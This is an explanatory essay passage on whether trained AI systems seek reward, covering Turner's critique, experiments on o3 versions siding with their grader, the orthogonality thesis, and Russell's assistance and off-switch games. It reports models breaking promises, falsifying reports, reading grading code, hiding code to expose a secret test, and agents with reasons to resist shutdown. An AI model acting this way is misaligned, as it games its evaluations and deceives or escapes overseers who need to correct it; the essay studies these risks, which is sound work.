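Some agents do not satisfy these premises. An AIXI with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior would never hold up the paper, because it expects permanent punishment for trying anything new. The fifth and sixth premises concern power, and an agent with few possible actions might want to reach the camera but be unable to. The argument also assumes that the agent chooses its actions by predicting reward. AIXI does this, but the coin-game program makes no predictions.

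### Turner's objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed that assumption in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). He imagined somebody training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot might later learn what the button does and could then seize it and press it, but Turner asked why it would want to, since training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin.

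Turner compared the robot to people who know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and refuse it, partly because they do not want to become addicts. Eric Drexler had made the related point in 2019 that designers often reward steps that have no value in themselves but lead towards a goal. Turner denied that caring strongly about reward was the default outcome of training, but he did not claim that no system would ever do so.

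Critics questioned the comparison with people because evolution gave human brains much besides reinforcement learning. People's refusal of heroin may therefore be poor evidence about a network that learns from reward alone.

A more serious reply is that long training might favour a robot that cares about the reward button over one that simply likes tidying. The first robot will put rubbish in the bin whenever that gets the button pressed, but it will also hide rubbish under a rug if its trainer can't tell the difference. It can therefore earn at least as much reward as the second, and more whenever the trainer makes a mistake. Turner's side can answer that this selection could take impractically long, and that reward is not a natural concept for a network to learn, since it plays no part in the world outside training.

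This answer is stronger for a cleaning robot than for a current language model, which has probably been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Højmark and colleagues expect a capable model to represent its user, its developer and its grader (the automated process that scores its work). Turner's argument still shows that learning from reward doesn't imply seeking it, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does.

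### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Such experiments are difficult because a reward-seeking system may behave exactly as its developers want. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A well-known program in a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race because it scored more points that way. It hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of reward. A language model might instead seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could pass a set of tests by hard-coding the answers, but solve the problem properly because it concluded that the graders would probably catch it.

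Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they describe generating thousands of fictional news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

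gap = R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single),

where R is the share of answers that mostly use single quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing authority is essential. In early trials without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise a test. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

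To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against the users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, which is good evidence that the later versions were not simply better at absorbing documents.

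Højmark and colleagues also used documents in which one authority valued finishing the task and the other valued honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed the tool to finish its work. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
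| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was usually honest if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had learned from the same documents that the leadership wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports produced similar results. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

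These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Still, the late version fits the label "reward-seeker" much better than the early one, and both came from the same run. The label applies to a model at a given stage and on given tasks, and does not follow from the training method.

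The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a training course, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A course project can miss an effect that a larger study would find, but Olmo 3 and o3 may also differ in the amount or variety of reinforcement learning they received.

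### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of its attempts at a task, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 50% of the rest. In a simplified form of training that copies only the successes, each round multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. After ten rounds, the model thinks about the grader in about 53% of attempts. But the model is also learning the task directly. If its other attempts became just as successful after five rounds, the share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader would stay at about 10%.

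*Physics of RL* models this race in more detail. The direct skill may catch up quickly if training uses a single environment, but with a thousand environments the model has to learn many separate skills. Asking what the grader wants is much the same habit in all of them, so practice in any one improves it. In simulations, reward-seeking could start extremely rare and still win if the environments were varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as the direct skills do. The author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking. A reader adds that arithmetic also works across many environments, so training could favour general skills that have nothing to do with reward.

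Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces such informal arguments with quantities that researchers can measure. Its framework describes which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, "reward maximiser" would describe some future systems better than it describes AlphaZero, which trained a separate network for each game. The prediction also raises a problem for the reward-is-enough hypothesis as a plan for building machines, because the rich environments that demand many abilities could also teach an agent to focus on how it is scored rather than on its task.

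### What a reward-seeker is after

Silver and Sutton suggested rewarding an agent according to its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader describes three ways such an agent could turn out. It might take over its own reward signal and set it as high as possible. It might force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, which really would improve the measurements. Or it might suggest sensible routines and encourage the user. The author replies that even the helpful coach could be a reward-seeker, a term that, in the author's usage, includes both a model that reasons about what the grader wants and one that reasons about which number is in a particular part of the computer's memory.

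Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument concerns an agent that pursues the reward number itself. The o3 experiments are weak evidence for that kind of agent, since they show only that a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. Other evidence is slightly stronger. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test. Both models were trying to learn how to score well, but neither had replaced the system that gave the scores.

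Asking only whether models seek reward may also be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who expects models to seek reward should take several similar motives just as seriously. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, describes these as a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. It finds that current models' cheating is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly seems to come from such motives.

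How a developer can address reward-seeking depends on the model's exact goal. If the model seeks its grader's approval, a more accurate grader will improve its behaviour, at least while it expects to be graded. If it seeks only the numerical reward, it would gain most by replacing the grader, however accurate the grader was.

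## Whether intelligence should be defined apart from the goals it serves

McCarthy's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's both measure how well an agent achieves goals, regardless of whether the goals are worth achieving. By either definition, a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that seeks only the reward number could be equally intelligent, if they are equally good at getting what they seek. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In Aristotle's example, a doctor takes it for granted that he should heal the patient and works out how to do it.

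Defining intelligence apart from goals lets researchers measure it without first deciding which goals are good. It also implies that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Some philosophers reject that implication, but Russell accepts it and concludes that AI researchers have been trying to build the wrong kind of machine.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, called this implication the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagined machines whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated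 goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. AIXI is the purest example, since it does the same calculation for every reward. Anyone who thinks that an intelligent agent must also choose worthwhile ends will reject the thesis, because by that standard a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is not very intelligent, however well it plans.

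Bostrom defends his definition with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, he argues that even if there are moral truths that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. This narrow definition suits Bostrom's purpose of predicting what powerful machines would do.

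The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, objects that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair when someone cites the thesis as evidence for the stronger claim. The goals machines end up with depend on how people build and train them.

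Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment, while the weak version requires them to be compatible in at least one. If powerful rivals punished a machine for having a certain goal, it might have to give up that goal, which would count against only the strong version.

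*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that completely separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may explain why the intelligent animals we know have fairly similar values. This evolutionary history is weaker evidence about machines, because developers can attach different aims to the same abilities. Højmark and colleagues, for example, trained copies of one model to please three different authorities.

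### Two meanings of one word

Bostrom's thesis is one premise of a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore a threat to humanity's existence.

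Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, which a superintelligent machine would have to a far greater degree. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

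They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to care only about paperclips might come to reject that goal. A machine that far exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs that play Go far better than any person are no threat, because their calculations cover only the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to take into account that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to consider killing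 its opponents would not also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, because he cannot think of any kind of reasoning that does not serve some goal. A superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but it could only judge whether one goal is better than another by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its present one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain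 a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

Häggström also denies that the Go program's conclusions are arbitrary. The program can consider any idea that people can, but part of being intelligent is rejecting false ones, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when neither affects the number of wins.

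Häggström acknowledges that this reply assumes there is no objective meaning of "better". If moral truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them, the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. He calls this combination of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but does not rule it out. Even then, humanity might not survive, since the moral truth might favour replacing people with something that feels more pleasure.

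Häggström has the stronger argument about widening the frame. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, so the example shows someone choosing new means to the same end. A machine could likewise reason about its off switch, its opponents and the electricity supply without questioning its final goal.

His reply is less convincing for machines without one definite final goal. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view, he answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, which he concedes is a bit circular. People usually revise a goal by weighing it against others they already have, and they are often unsure what they want. A language model trained on human writing and then on several kinds of reward may be more like a person in this respect than like the maximiser. Reflection might then change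 its goals, though not necessarily for the better.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the philosophical one. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

### Objectives that nobody can state completely

Russell criticises the field for bad design of this kind. In what he calls the "standard model", people build machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied from outside. Reinforcement learning and large parts of control theory, statistics and economics follow this model. He thinks it has served AI well but is "a mistake", because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly.

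Unlike chess, driving does not come with its own objective. Telling a self-driving car to reach its destination safely is not enough because, as Russell and Norvig point out, every trip involves some risk from other drivers, so a car that put safety before everything else would stay in the garage. Its designer has to decide how much risk to accept to reach the destination, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside.

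An incomplete objective does more harm as the machine pursuing it becomes more capable. Russell's slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* give the example of a program that chooses what people see on social media to maximise clicks. The program can get more clicks by learning what people want to see, or by changing people so that they become more predictable. Russell sums this up as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" Measurement is needed to establish how much real platforms have changed people in this way, but a program able to do so would better meet its objective.

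Even winning at chess is a dangerous objective for a machine that can act beyond the board. Russell and Norvig imagine it blackmailing its opponent, or bribing the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking. They stress that neither would be unintelligent, since both follow from making victory the only objective. The objective of Silver and colleagues' pebble collector has the same flaw, because a reward that counts only pebbles gives it no reason to preserve the beach for anyone else. In a laboratory, a developer who notices a mistake like this can reset the system and correct the objective. Once the system is deployed, the damage may already be done, and the machine may resist correction. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could no longer fetch the coffee.

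### Intelligent machines and beneficial machines

Russell explains how the field went wrong with three sentences, which in slightly simpler words are:

- Humans are intelligent to the extent that our actions are likely to achieve our objectives.
- Machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives.
- Machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve our objectives.

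The second sentence applies the first to machines. It makes sense for people to be good at getting what they want, but a machine that achieves its objectives is useful to people only if they share those objectives. In an earlier set of slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell comments that "we don't want machines that are intelligent in this sense".

The third sentence could be a new definition of intelligence or a separate aim for the field. Russell uses a different word in it, "beneficial", which suggests a separate aim. But in *If We Succeed* he calls for "a change in the definition of AI itself". The new definition concerns a machine's relation to the people it serves rather than to its own objective.

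The third sentence works better as an aim than as a definition. Suppose a travel program always finds the cheapest flight. It helps a student with little money and harms a surgeon who has to arrive by morning, but its abilities are the same in both cases. A definition that made it intelligent for one customer and stupid for the other would be confusing. It would also be odd to call a machine unintelligent for doing harm when its cleverness is what makes it dangerous. And a machine needs the ability described in the second sentence to benefit anyone much.

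On this reading, Russell can keep the usual definition of intelligence while rejecting the unspoken assumption that building more of it is always good. The machines he proposes still maximise expected utility, but the utility is that of people, and the machines are uncertain what it is.

The fourth edition of his textbook with Norvig, published in 2020, adopted this position. In the first three editions, the designer gave the machine its objective. The fourth calls this standard model a useful guide but "probably not the right model in the long run". According to the publisher's description, its basic definition of an AI system no longer assumes that the objective is fixed and known. It adds material on how machines can learn preferences by watching people, and what to do when those preferences are inconsistent. However, Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material still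 follows the standard model, because almost all research has.

### Learning what somebody wants

Russell's alternative is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In the simplest version, a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward the person might have, and updates it by observing what the person does. The person's choices, commands, requests and inaction all count as evidence.

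*Provably Beneficial AI* gives an example in which a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. A robot knows that the two values add up to a dollar but considers every split equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If the person considers only the first move, the best choice is to make two staples, which are worth $1.02. But the robot will conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the first move is worth only $1.00, but the robot will conclude that the two values are nearly equal and make 50 more of each, for a total of $51. The person therefore does better by giving up two cents on the first move to teach the robot about their preferences. Russell describes the situation as a game between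 the two because the robot must also recognise that the person's choice may be a lesson.

Russell argues that a robot this unsure of what people want can still act. It can infer from an instruction to fetch coffee that the person values coffee more than it would otherwise have assumed. The robot can remain unsure about everything else as long as it leaves everything else alone, which is usually safe because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. This works well for fetching coffee but is less helpful for running a power station, where almost any decision affects people whose wishes the robot does not know.

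### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues used an assistance game to work out when a robot would let someone switch it off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). In the game, the robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Doing nothing is worth 0.

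| Rob's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---:|
| Book at once | (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 | 10 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Ask Alice | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 | 18 |

If Alice would like the hotel (a 60% chance), she approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average. If she would dislike it (a 40% chance), she refuses, and the result is worth 0 instead of an average loss of 20. Asking is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 more than booking at once.

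Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot considering an action never does worse by deferring to a person who always decides rationally. It does better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working even if nobody tells it to.

The result depends on Alice's refusal giving Rob information about what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking her would be worth only 5, compared with 10 for booking without asking, so Rob should book without asking. A robot of this kind would not protect itself against Alice, but it would protect itself against a lightning strike, because the strike reveals nothing about what she wants.

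### Wrong answers and wrong beliefs

Real people make mistakes, so whether a robot should defer to a person depends on how often the person is wrong as well as how unsure the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. In the hotel example, asking Alice is worth 18 when she answers correctly and −8 when she doesn't. If she is wrong a fixed share of the time, Rob should still ask unless that share is more than about 31%.

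A confident robot has much less reason to ask. Neth considers a version in which the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If the answer he gets is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The error rate could easily exceed that, since Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

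*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports a debate about whether it is desirable or a flaw for an agent to ignore a shutdown command from someone likely to choose badly. If the agent's confidence is justified, the person would want it to ignore a mistaken command. But people most need an off switch when the agent's confidence is not justified. Neth discusses one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A sufficiently confident agent might carry out the plan without asking anyone.

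Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deferring to gathering free information, which can never make a standard utility maximiser worse off on average. Neth points out that an agent that gathers information can still do as it likes afterwards, whereas one that defers has to accept the answer. If Alice is unreliable, Rob loses nothing by hearing her opinion and then ignoring it. But an agent built to put extra weight on certainty, as many people do in Allais's paradox, may refuse even free information in case it is misleading.

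The robot's prior can also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the reward function a programmer supplies can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the programmer mistakenly tells Rob that the hotel's value to Alice lies between 0 and 60. Rob then expects 30 whether or not it asks her, and if there is any chance that she will refuse by mistake, it does better to book at once. If the true range starts at −40, Rob may book a hotel that Alice would have rightly refused.

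Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the approach. Russell wanted to spare designers from specifying an objective exactly, but now they have to specify the robot's beliefs about it, which may be equally hard. The two tasks differ somewhat, since a prior can cover many possibilities. Rob's programmer does not need to know Alice's taste in hotels, only to allow for the chance that she will hate this one. But a prior can also be too broad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

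Carey would prefer a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of it works, even if the rest contains mistakes. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unneeded shutdown. The toddler in the car would not meet the second condition.

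### Deference that fades

The more Rob learns about Alice, the less it gains by asking her. The gain was 8 when the hotel's value could be anything from −40 to 60, and 0.5 when Rob was 90% sure she would like the hotel. Once Rob is certain she will like it, the gain is zero, and any chance that she will refuse by mistake is a reason not to ask.

If Rob is right, this does no harm. A good human assistant also stops asking about things the employer has approved many times. But a robot can be certain and wrong, and it cannot work out from its own calculations which certainties are mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who are not fully rational, and warns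 against machine-learning models that fail to account for uncertainty, because a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about those people's preferences.

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Language models have such a source, since they were trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike.

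It is also unclear how far the theory describes language models. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of them, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A chatbot may ask a clarifying question because it has worked out that the answer would be valuable, or because training rewarded it for asking. A reward-seeking model, like the late version of o3, may be unsure what its grader will reward and have good reason to find out, but it will defer to a user only if it expects the grader to reward that.

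### Whose preferences count

Alice is one person with settled tastes, but most decisions affect many people, whose tastes conflict and change. Russell's slides cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that applies when everyone has the same beliefs about the future. If no change to a policy could make someone better off without making someone else worse off, the policy maximises a weighted sum of people's preferences. Where beliefs differ, Russell and two colleagues found that the weights should shift towards the people whose predictions turn out to be correct. A robot with two owners would therefore come to favour the better forecaster. The theorem does not determine the initial weights, and a weighted sum cannot express a preference for equal shares, such as the relief agency's.

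Russell suggests giving no weight to preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy. Most people would probably agree about sadism, but this is the designer's moral judgement, and a robot could not learn it just by observing what people want. A robot that learns from behaviour also has to allow for people's mistakes. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid such errors, the machine needs some understanding of how people think.

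People's preferences also change over time, so a machine has to serve either the preferences they have today or those they will have in ten years. A machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences could also change them, by making people want things that are easier to provide, much as the social media program gets more clicks by making people predictable. Uncertainty about what people want does not prevent this.

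Russell treats all of these as open research problems, and they don't justify returning to the standard model. A designer who writes down a fixed objective also has to decide whose preferences count and whether the machine may change them, but may do so without noticing. Russell is less hopeful about enforcement. Even if researchers learned to build provably beneficial machines, somebody could still build one that pursued a fixed objective, and given the world's record with malicious software, he sees little reason to expect that anyone could stop them.
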